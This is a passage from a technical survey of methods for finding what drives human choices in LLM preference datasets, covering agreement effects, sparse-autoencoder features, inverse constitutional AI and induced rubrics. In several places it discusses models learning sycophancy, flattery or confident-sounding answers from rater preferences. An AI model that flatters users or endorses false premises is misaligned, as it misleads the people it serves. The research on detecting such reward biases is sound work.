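In HelpSteer2-Preference, only 1.4% of justifications mentioned agreement with the user or imitation of their style. Comparing this figure with the HH-RLHF result does not establish that raters reward agreement and leave it out of their reasons, because the raters and their tasks differed. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves, while HelpSteer's raters had instructions to prefer a response that challenges a false premise. The HelpSteer figure is also a share of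 justifications, whereas the HH-RLHF figure is a change in a response's chance of being chosen. A fair comparison would require running the same regression on HelpSteer's choices.

### When agreeing with the user is appropriate

GPT-4's question about agreement covered both good and bad behaviour. An assistant that gives a vegetarian a meatless recipe matches the user's preferences, and so does one that tells a tenant what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having an LLM judge whether each user's claim was valid and place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

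They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, people from five countries chose among four answers. The "gap" in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons where the preferred response agreed more minus the share where it agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
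|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

When one response agreed with the user more than the other did, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF fairly well but not Arena, where the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages, so an agreeable response agrees with the voter, which may make agreement more attractive.

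Unlike the regression weights, these gaps don't control for other features, and an agreeable response may also be longer or more polite. Sharma and colleagues got somewhat closer to isolating agreement by having models write responses to 266 misconceptions. One response corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other agreed as convincingly as possible. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They were not allowed to look anything up and did not necessarily hold the misconception themselves, so the experiment measures how well people resist a persuasive false argument rather than how much they enjoy being agreed with.

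### Features that nobody chose in advance

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a model to find features in the responses instead of naming them in advance. Their method has four steps.

The first step uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (here, 1,536) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers embed responses A and B and subtract B's list from A's. The result, $e_A - e_B$, captures how the responses differ, but people can't interpret its individual numbers.

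Next, they train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a sparse one, most entries of the code must be zero. Leaving out some constants, it can be written as

$$z = \text{top}\big(W(e_A - e_B)\big), \qquad e_A - e_B \approx Dz.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $D$ to make the rebuilt difference as accurate as possible. The code $z$ has 32 entries, and "top" sets all but the largest to zero, leaving an average of four per pair. Because so few are left, each entry tends to represent a contrast that recurs across many pairs, such as lists against paragraphs. Its value is positive if A has more of the feature and negative if B does. In the deposit example, one entry might be positive because A gives more steps, and another negative because B warns of a risk. The autoencoder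 is trained without the choices, so it also learns differences that don't matter to raters.

In the third step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with extreme values for a feature and describes how the responses differ. A smaller model tests the description on 300 other pairs by selecting the response in each pair that fits it better. The researchers keep a feature only if these selections correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to compress data.

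Finally, a logistic regression estimates the effect of each feature $j$ on the choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Each feature has its own regression, so only length is held equal.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, votes on Reddit comments, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. They removed questions with objectively correct answers. For five of the datasets, they compared predictions from the sparse features with those of a reward model trained on the same choices. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a pair that A won above a pair that B won, so guessing scores 0.5.

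| Dataset | Sparse features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the method, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

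HH-RLHF is the exception, and it is also the dataset on which 23 named features did about as well as a large reward model. The samples and measures differ, but one likely reason is that GPT-4 read the whole conversation, while the autoencoder received only the responses. Whether a response agrees with the user is hard to judge without knowing what the user said. Movva and colleagues list no feature for agreement with the user in any of the seven datasets, though one Reddit feature includes not challenging the premise. An open search can therefore miss an influence on raters' choices that a well-chosen question would detect.

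### Unexpected preferences and their uses

Some of the results were familiar, such as a preference for direct answers and for lists. Others were not:

- **Arena:** Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers read the pairs with the highest values for this feature and found that voters had usually picked sexual or otherwise harmful content over a refusal to write it.
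- **HH-RLHF:** Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question cost 14 points, which could teach a model to sound sure of everything.
- **PRISM:** Participants disliked definite opinions (−8) but disliked a refusal to give any opinion on a controversial topic even more (−14).
- **Community Alignment:** Emphasising environmental sustainability cost 34 points.

Movva and colleagues used the first result to change the Arena data, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for refusal. They then trained a small reward model on the changed data. The swap raised the model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. It also changed the Arena scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 112. Swapping the responses overrules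 the voters rather than describing their preferences better, but the refusal feature made it possible to find which pairs to swap.

Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each preference varies between people. In Community Alignment, the weight on paragraphs instead of lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between raters. By the model's estimate, about 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. Learning a personal weight for this feature from 16 of a rater's conversations improved predictions by up to 1.1%. They chose to personalize formatting because adapting political content to each user could create echo chambers.

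### Refusals in three datasets

Preferences found in one dataset may not hold in another. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compared MultiPref, Arena and PRISM on 40 traits, most of them taken from earlier research and online discussions. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which response in each pair showed more of a trait, or that neither stood out. The researchers compared these labels with people's choices using a version of Cohen's kappa, which is negative if the response with more of the trait usually loses. The table converts kappa into the share of pairs that the response with more of the trait won.

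| Trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 59% | 13% | 34% |
| Agrees more with the user | 52% | 66% | 56% |
| Agrees with the user even if wrong | 32% | 65% | 46% |
| Has more structured formatting | 75% | 62% | 73% |

Refusing made a response more likely to win in MultiPref and much less likely to win in Arena. The two groups of raters may still agree about refusals, because MultiPref's prompts come from several sources, including a dataset about harmlessness, so its refusals may more often have been justified. Findeis and colleagues caution that even the same people may reward different traits in a different context. Rationales from one dataset are therefore a poor check on features from another.

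The toolkit's main measure, strength, multiplies kappa by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the responses. For refusals that share is only 5% in MultiPref, 7% in Arena and 16% in PRISM, so their strength is close to zero in all three (0.01, −0.05 and −0.05). Strength is useful for finding what matters across a whole dataset, but it can hide a rare trait with a large effect. Despite the low strength of refusals in Arena, changing 1,000 labels there made a large difference to the safety of a reward model.

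### Unreliable names and missing variation

A feature's name is a model's guess at what a set of numbers means. In tests by Movva and colleagues, a feature's values had an average correlation of 0.33 with the labels based on its name. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The names are good enough to suggest which pairs to read, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading the pairs before drawing conclusions.

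Starting from a fixed list of traits avoids this guess, but a model still has to recognise each trait. In *Feedback Forensics*, Gemini's labels for which response showed more of a trait matched those of two of the paper's authors in 88% of cases on average, but in only 64% for factual correctness. Its labels for correctness also tended to go with length, formatting and confidence. Some of that link may be real, but if Gemini mislabels long, confident answers as correct, part of the apparent reward for correctness is actually a reward for length and confidence. The results also depend on which model does the labelling. When Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-5.1-Chat with GPT-4o, Gemini's labels showed almost no difference in casual language (0.03), while Claude Haiku 4.5's showed a large one (0.63).

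No method can detect a preference for something that never varies between responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values, but PRISM took its answers from 21 models, while Community Alignment told one model to write four answers with diverse values. The features from PRISM are largely about tone and whether the model engages with a topic. Those from Community Alignment are more about content, such as luxury, tradition or community.

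If both answers about the deposit assume that the tenant is in the right, the choice between them doesn't show whether the rater values candour. But the rater could still write that neither answer mentions the scratch. Rationales can therefore reveal a quality that both responses lack, which an analysis of choices alone cannot do. A researcher can then produce responses that differ in that quality and collect new choices.

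### Using reasons to choose between features

Some pairs in Community Alignment include the rater's explanation, which Movva and colleagues did not use to find their features. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the features active in that pair, about four on average. Explanations mentioned at least one active feature in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

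This is good evidence that the features correspond to differences people notice. It is weaker evidence of what drove the choices, because the features were active whichever response the rater preferred, and a match counted even if the rater disliked a quality that the feature described favourably. A rater who describes the responses accurately will often produce a match, even if something else decided their choice. Explanations that match no feature may be more useful for finding new criteria. In one, a rater praised a plot outline for being the most structured, but the strongest feature for that response was about time management.

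Reasons can also help when one feature stands in for another. Movva and colleagues think the penalty for sustainability was really a penalty for irrelevance. In one pair, a user asked for outfits for a formal event. The preferred response suggested a tuxedo, while the rejected one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

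When sustainability and irrelevance nearly always occur together, a regression can't reliably divide the weight between them. Suppose that 40 raters complain that an answer strayed from the question, and two complain about environmental advice as such. Irrelevance is then the better candidate to test. The count doesn't settle the matter, because "off topic" is also the more respectable complaint, and someone tired of hearing about the climate might prefer to write that. New pairs can separate the two explanations:

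| New response | If raters dislike sustainability | If raters dislike digressions |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses sustainability when the user asked about it | Penalty | No penalty |
| Strays into another subject, such as budgeting | No penalty | Penalty |

The rationales help the researcher choose which pairs to collect. Without them, the researcher might have tested sustainability against length or tone and learned little.

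### Randomised edits

New pairs can still differ in ways nobody measured, so the strongest test is again to edit one response and assign the versions at random. The same design can separate two features that usually occur together. If a researcher suspects that Arena's voters prefer responses that agree with them, but those responses also tend to be warm, they can write four versions of one response: agreeing and warm, agreeing and neutral, disagreeing and warm, disagreeing and neutral. Each voter compares one version, picked at random, with the same opposing response. Agreement is then unrelated to warmth, and the average difference in win rate between the agreeing and disagreeing versions estimates the effect of agreement, provided the edits changed nothing else.

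Such an experiment needs roughly 1,100 choices for the agreeing versions, and as many for the disagreeing ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 56%, which is about the size of the largest effects in the regression by Sharma and colleagues. Because they need so many choices, it makes sense to reserve these experiments for features that have already predicted choices or that raters keep mentioning.

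The experiment also tests whether the reasons voters give match what decided their choices. If agreement raises the win rate by 6 percentage points, then at least 6 in every 100 voters who saw an agreeing version chose it because it agreed. If only 1 in 100 mentions agreement when asked for a reason, most of those voters left out something that decided their choice. Conversely, if 30 in 100 praise the agreeing version for taking the user's side, but it wins no more often than the version that disagrees, the praise is a poor guide to what decides the vote.

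## Having a language model write the reasons behind recorded choices

When a preference dataset has no rationales, a researcher can show a language model a preference pair, reveal which response won, and ask why. The researcher repeats this for many pairs and then reduces the answers to a short list of criteria, which is a form of rubric induction. Unlike the sparse autoencoder, the language model produces criteria in words and is given the outcome from the start.

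If a model is told that the rater in the tenant example preferred B, it may propose that B admits a weakness in the user's case, that B is shorter, or that B leaves out a letter nobody asked for. All three explanations fit the preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference between two responses doesn't identify which criteria either of them met. The model's reasons are therefore hypotheses about the rater's choice, and they need to be tested on other choices.

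### Inverse Constitutional AI

Before *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this idea into an optimisation problem. In constitutional AI, a training method, a model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. The inverse problem starts from the judgments and looks for a list $c$ of at most $n$ principles that lets a model $M$ reproduce them:

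$$\max_c \ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the recorded choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices the model makes when it follows the list. Agreement is the share of pairs where the two match. Nobody can search every possible list, so the method approximates the answer in five steps:

1. A model reads each pair, with the winner marked, and proposes several principles, such as preferring the more polite response.
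2. A clustering algorithm groups proposals with similar meanings.
3. The method keeps one random proposal from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first response, the second or neither.
5. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top $n$.

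The 10% cutoff removes principles that are too specific to generalise, but it can also remove rare criteria with large effects, such as refusals in Arena. Someone looking for unstated criteria should lower the cutoff and collect more pairs.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with human choices. They built lists from 65 pairs and evaluated them on 65 others. With the original choices, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a list as with one, because its choices already matched most of theirs. When the researchers reversed every human choice, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same lists, did no better than chance.

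A model can also propose reasons that few raters would write, such as choosing an answer because it was too long. In a larger test, a principle favouring overly long responses picked the preferred response in 57.1% of the Arena pairs where it applied and 57.7% of those in PRISM. Another principle, which favoured neutrality over information, picked the preferred response 58.0% of the time in PRISM but only 40.8% in Arena.

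### Why a list of criteria is not a decision rule

Suppose the method produces three principles for the deposit question: prefer the response with more complete steps, the one with a letter ready to send, and the one that admits weaknesses in the user's case. The first two favour A and the third favours B. A majority vote picks A, but B wins if the third principle takes priority because it has the best record on past choices. An LLM judge given all three principles could pick either response.

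Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters with six language models on AlpacaEval, Arena and PRISM. They separated the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which response each principle favours, and an executor combines those votes into a choice. They also tested a refined version of the method, which discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing the model cases where they succeeded and failed. The table gives averages on held-out pairs.

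| Executor | Choices reproduced, original principles | Choices reproduced, refined principles | Agreement with LLM judge, original | Agreement with LLM judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
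| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Refinement barely helped the LLM judge but improved the majority vote by about four percentage points. The original principles were often narrow or vague. The judge could compensate with its own preferences, but a majority vote depends only on the principles. Many refined principles contain an exception, such as preferring practical steps unless the user asked for general concepts, so the list itself includes part of the rule for combining principles.

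A single decision tree did worst, and Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. A tree checks one principle at a time, and each branch ends in a decision. To reproduce a majority vote among an odd number $d$ of principles, every branch that ends in "A" must include at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for A. That leaves at most $(d-1)/2$ votes unchecked, so one branch covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ combinations of votes. A wins in $2^{d-1}$ combinations, so the tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ branches. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 branches, so a small tree has to rely on only a few of the principles.

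The wording of a principle doesn't fully determine which response a model will pick when applying it either. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured in 72.2% of cases for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. One model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task. Models seem to interpret principles differently, but most of their disagreement could come from each model's inconsistency.

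A weighted sum is another way to combine criteria, but *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that it assumes they contribute independently and linearly. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, a draft letter is valuable only when the law in it is correct. A weighted sum also requires setting the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a model does this by comparing a prompt's criteria two at a time and judging which is more important, because earlier research had found models' numerical ratings inconsistent. Unlike revealed weights, these weights reflect the model's judgment of what should matter.

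### Different lists that fit equally well

Clifford and colleagues built one list of principles for PRISM with DeepSeek-V3.1 and another with GPT-4o-mini. An LLM judge reproduced 65.7% of held-out choices using the first list and 66.0% using the second, though the lists had little in common. DeepSeek's principles included showing an understanding of the user's concern and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. The researchers picked these two runs because their accuracy was so close, so the comparison shows that different lists can reach similar accuracy, but not how often they do.

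Criteria that occur together, such as detail and length, can replace each other with little loss of accuracy. Many principles also rarely apply. Half of those in DeepSeek's list applied to no more than about 2% of the pairs used to build it, so replacing them would change few predictions. An LLM judge that finds nothing relevant in a list can also use its default preferences, as GPT-4o did successfully on AlpacaEval with no list.

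Researchers who want to know which criteria matter should run the method several times with different models. A criterion that appears in every run is a better candidate than one that appears only once, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes about what people like.

### Auto-Rubric and the claim that 70 pairs suffice

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method in which the model checks each explanation. The model proposes criteria for a pair of responses, then judges the pair by them. If its judgment doesn't match the recorded choice, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On pairs from HelpSteer3, the criteria led to the recorded choice about 86% of the time at first and 96% after revision. A model that is given the recorded choice and can keep revising will find criteria to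 fit almost any choice, including one the rater made carelessly.

The method then selects a varied subset of the criteria. It turns each criterion into an embedding and looks for a set $R$ with a high value of

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\right),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of criteria and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. The value is higher when the criteria differ in meaning, so a near-duplicate adds little or even lowers it. After 70 pairs, new criteria had stopped adding enough, and the method ended with about 60. Xie and colleagues conclude that 1.5% of the data suffices because the rest repeats the same principles.

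The stopping rule is weak evidence for that. It measures how varied the criteria are rather than how well they predict choices, and its formula makes the measure harder to raise as the list grows. With the paper's settings and embeddings of length 1, adding a criterion unlike all the others to a list of 60 would raise the measure by only about 0.001, half the required minimum. The gains eventually became negative, which indicates real overlap, but the process would have stopped at around this size even without that overlap.

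Accuracy on other benchmarks is better evidence. The table gives averages over RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Criteria given to the judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Instructions written by people for Arena-Hard | 82.3% | 82.9% | 87.8% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.5% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| Auto-Rubric | 84.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |

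The criteria from the 70 pairs added 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points to the accuracy of judges that were already right more than 80% of the time. Xie and colleagues point out that Qwen3-8B with their criteria beat a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. But the comparison doesn't account for what Qwen3-8B had learned before it received the criteria. Seventy pairs may be enough to direct a capable judge, but this result doesn't show that they contain nearly everything raters care about.

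Xie and colleagues also repeated the process five times with different samples. Each run produced a different list, but the standard deviation of the lists' scores was less than half a percentage point. This is good evidence that the accuracy is stable, and more evidence that accuracy isn't enough to choose one list over the others.

The final list has five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clear presentation, thorough coverage, and faithfulness to a story or context. The first four closely resemble the attributes that HelpSteer's raters already scored. Only the last looks like a possible unstated criterion. In one case, it led a judge to check whether an Indonesian recipe specified sweet soy sauce instead of ordinary soy sauce.

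### Comparing induced criteria with human ones

For *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many where the rejected response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Seven LLM judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the experts' criteria than with criteria they had each written from the prompt. With only two randomly chosen expert criteria per prompt, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% with a full set of its own.

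One user asked for Java code to convert any SQL query into a MongoDB query. The experts wanted the response to acknowledge that covering every case is unrealistic. As in the tenant example, the model's criteria omitted candour. They required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned and assumed the request could be met in full, so they favoured a response that claimed to handle everything over one that was honest about its limits.

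Even with good criteria, the judge could combine them poorly. In another case, the essential requirements were a real NFL quarterback and the screenplay format. The judge noted that neither response had a real quarterback, but then simply counted how many criteria each response met. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking which criteria are binding or giving them explicit weights.

The judges in this comparison wrote criteria from the prompt alone. Auto-Rubric scored 56.8%, and 76.2% of its criteria matched none of the experts' criteria. However, Zhang and colleagues group it with the methods that derive criteria from the prompt, so we may learn little from this result about the fixed list that Auto-Rubric induces from choices. An unmatched criterion can also be good, since the experts listed only what they considered essential.

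Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, did induce criteria from choices, using 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that the winner satisfies better than the loser, instead of describing a good response in general. The method collects these in a bank of about 1,000 criteria and scores a pair with

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i.$$

$z_i$ is an LLM's verdict on which response does better on criterion $i$, $w_i$ is the criterion's overall weight, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to prompt $x$. Training minimises $\log(1+e^{-F})$, as in logistic regression, so the products $\alpha_i(x) w_i$ are revealed weights that change with the prompt.

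The method then takes the pairs that the bank ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin, and prompts a model for criteria that would separate the two responses in each pair. Sun and colleagues named the method after support vectors, the cases closest to the boundary in a classic type of classifier. To create more difficult pairs, a model also writes plausible but worse alternatives to preferred responses. No person judges these alternatives, so the bank's criteria partly reflect the model's view of what makes a response worse.

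The table gives accuracy on RubricBench, always with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge from the prompt | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, six criteria with learned weights | 82.8% |
| The same six criteria, equally weighted | 64.3% |
| Only the criterion ranked highest | 81.5% |
| Written by experts | 83.1% |

The induced criteria almost matched the experts' without anyone writing criteria for each prompt. Most of the benefit came from ranking them. One well-chosen criterion did nearly as well as six, while weighting the criteria equally lowered performance by 18.5 percentage points. For most prompts, one criterion is nearly enough, so the problem of combining criteria hardly arises.

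These results may not carry over to other data. HelpSteer3 is one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples with overlapping text, but the bank may still reflect HelpSteer3's guidelines and its raters' preferences. Across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, the method averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without criteria.

It is also hard to tell which criteria produced the results. Code and STEM questions make up almost half of RubricBench, but criteria classified under those subjects account for only 34 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues report. That total is also far more than six per pair. Most code must have been judged by general criteria or criteria from other subjects. Of the bank's 159 criteria about code, 118 concern format, such as whether the code appears in a marked block.

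The induced criteria nearly tied with the experts' criteria, but the two sets often failed on different pairs. In 13.3% of pairs only the induced criteria gave the right answer, and in 13.5% only the experts' did. For example, when a user asked for a better version of a personal statement, the induced criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten statement. The bank had no criterion for whether a response had done the task. The experts' criteria failed on a polite email, where they favoured a long reply with topics the user hadn't asked for. At least one set was right in 96% of pairs, so using both could help, if someone finds a way to decide which to trust when they disagree.

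The latest comparison, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), uses no recorded choices. Its method uses a prompt, sample responses from a strong and a weak model, and experts' notes where a dataset includes them. It drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria the strong model meets most often relative to the weak one. It then looks for missing requirements and removes criteria that the weak model meets noticeably more often or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

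On four benchmarks with expert rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' responses to each task by both the generated and the expert rubric. The average rank correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the next best method. This agreement is modest, and the researchers recommend that experts review the generated rubrics. On RubricBench, Rubricon's accuracy was 59.8%, half a percentage point above the next best method, a difference well within the margin of error. This accuracy counts only pairs with clearly different scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the 82.8% above.

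Assuming that the stronger model gives better responses is reasonable for medical or financial tasks but risky for qualities that get worse as models improve. If the stronger model flatters users more than the weaker one, a criterion against flattery will look misaligned, and the method will tend to remove it.

### Does a fitted reason amount to confabulation?

When a model explains a choice it already knows, its explanation resembles confabulation. The model is in a similar position to Nisbett and Wilson's observers, except that it also knows the outcome. Accounting for a known choice must be easy if Auto-Rubric can do it for 96% of them.

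But a researcher doesn't have to believe the explanation, because they can test whether the principle predicts choices the model hasn't seen. The experiments by Findeis and colleagues support both the objection and this reply. When they kept the model's proposals without testing and filtering them, accuracy fell on every dataset, and with reversed choices the judges no longer beat chance. With testing and filtering, the lists helped GPT-4o reproduce reversed choices it had not seen, a demanding test because a judge can't pass it by following its own taste.

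Some induced reasons have not been tested on held-out choices. In PRISM, people from one region liked the model Mistral-7B more than other participants did, and a list of reasons induced from 30 of their choices suggested that they valued conciseness. Findeis and colleagues had too few pairs to hold any back, so this explanation remains a guess. They warn that people could pick whichever explanation suits their prejudices about a group.

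A principle that passes may still not be one that any rater used. Some of the AlpacaEval lists favoured verbose or redundant responses, but Findeis and colleagues doubt that raters consciously followed such a rule. Raters may have preferred longer answers because they contain honest warnings, for example, and separating the two explanations would require edited responses. The researchers stress that a list can't reconstruct anyone's reasoning, and their software displays a warning saying so with every list it produces.

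### Human and model rationales as sources of criteria

No study appears to have compared human and model rationales as sources of criteria. RubricBench compares human and model criteria, but its experts wrote theirs without seeing the responses, so they weren't explaining a choice. The two sources probably differ, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques sometimes didn't match the raters' even when it chose correctly.

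HelpSteer3-Preference has the data such a study would need. A researcher could build one list of criteria from the raters' justifications and another from a model's explanations of the same choices, using the same grouping method and number of criteria for both. The researcher would then estimate weights for both lists in the same way and compare their predictions on new pairs. A third list, built from justifications shuffled among the pairs, would show how much the grouping model contributes by itself.

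Counting how often each criterion comes up would be misleading, since people and models have different habits about what they mention. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, offer a way to correct for this. They ask a model how two texts differ and treat its answers as noisy data. If the texts differ by $\Delta_k$ on feature $k$, the chance that the model mentions the feature is

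$$\sigma\big(\log(2\cosh \Delta_k) + \gamma_k\big),$$

where $\gamma_k$ is how readily the model brings that feature up. With $\gamma_k = -3$, it mentions the feature 9% of the time when the texts are equal and 27% when they differ by 2. A rarely mentioned feature can therefore still be an important difference, and silence carries some information too.

In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all 16 target features that Arnaudo and colleagues had planted. A model asked to read the whole set at once missed some of them and merged others. A researcher could fit the same formula separately to raters' justifications and to a model's explanations. A quality such as friendliness, which raters might notice but seldom write down, would then have a low $\gamma_k$ for raters and perhaps a higher one for the model.

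## How much of a shared preference any written list can capture

Lists of criteria, whether written by people or models, fail to predict some choices. Noise and undiscovered criteria explain part of the shortfall, and the rest could be a shared preference that no list can express. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure this inexpressible part by comparing the best lists they could build with models trained directly on the choices. If a trained model predicts new choices better than the list does, the choices contain information that the list lacks.

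The CreativePreferences dataset has 2.8 million texts from software, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Its preferences come from decisions people had already made, not from ratings collected for the study. The researchers sorted these decisions into three types: verdicts, curation and community votes. In a verdict, someone accepts or rejects a text, as when the maintainer of a software project merges a proposed change. In curation, experts pick a few winners from a large pool. Community votes include upvotes and academic citations. The dataset has 42 prediction tasks, but only 28 have the results needed for the comparison.

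### Programs, written criteria and a full model

The first predictor uses only programs. For a change to software, a program can check whether tests that used to fail now pass. The second adds written criteria, such as whether the author explains in the message what changed and why. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, applies each criterion to each text, and another model learns from past choices how to combine the scores. The third predictor, the full model, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the texts and the recorded choices. Spangher and colleagues trained it with and without the criterion scores and used whichever version did better.

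They drew on four methods for discovering criteria:

- AutoMetrics shows an LLM some texts with their outcomes and asks for criteria that would predict them. The researchers extended it by showing the LLM the texts it had got wrong and asking again.
- HypoGeniC keeps up to 20 hypotheses about what predicts the outcome, and replaces some whenever ten wrongly predicted examples have piled up.
- ExperiGen has one model propose 30 hypotheses in each of four rounds, while another tests them on 300 texts with known outcomes.
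- HypotheSAEs finds features with a sparse autoencoder and has an LLM name them, much like the method that Movva and colleagues later used on preference pairs.

Some criteria also came from a collection of 53,413 that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. The researchers then reworded each criterion until the judge applied it consistently, without checking whether the new wording improved predictions.

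### AUC and the articulated share

Spangher and colleagues score each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), the measure by which Movva and colleagues compared sparse features with a reward model. Here it is the chance of ranking a random winning text above a random losing one, so guessing scores 0.5. The articulated share compares how far the criteria and the full model get beyond guessing:

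$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC of criteria} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of full model} - 0.5}.$$

One task is to predict which stories get more upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt. The criteria score 0.665 and the full model scores 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria capture 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over chance.

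The denominator of the 57% share is only what one fairly small model learned from the available data, and it was still rising by about 0.03 each time the training data doubled. One more doubling at that rate would lower the share to 51% with the same readers and criteria, so the 57% doesn't measure how much of readers' taste can be put into words.

The numerator can rise too. The 0.665 comes from the researchers' own search, apparently their extended AutoMetrics, although the paper describes pooling the criteria from all four methods. Adding the other methods' criteria raises the score to 0.703 and the share to 70%.

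### Removing spurious signals

A full model can use anything that correlates with the outcome, such as the hour at which someone posted a joke. Spangher and colleagues therefore tested candidate features for signs that they were spurious. If a feature still predicts the outcome after the words of each text have been scrambled, it probably reflects vocabulary or length rather than the argument or plot. If it stops predicting the outcome among texts of the same length or date, then length or date explained the original prediction. An LLM made the final decision on whether a feature reflected the quality of the work or its circumstances.

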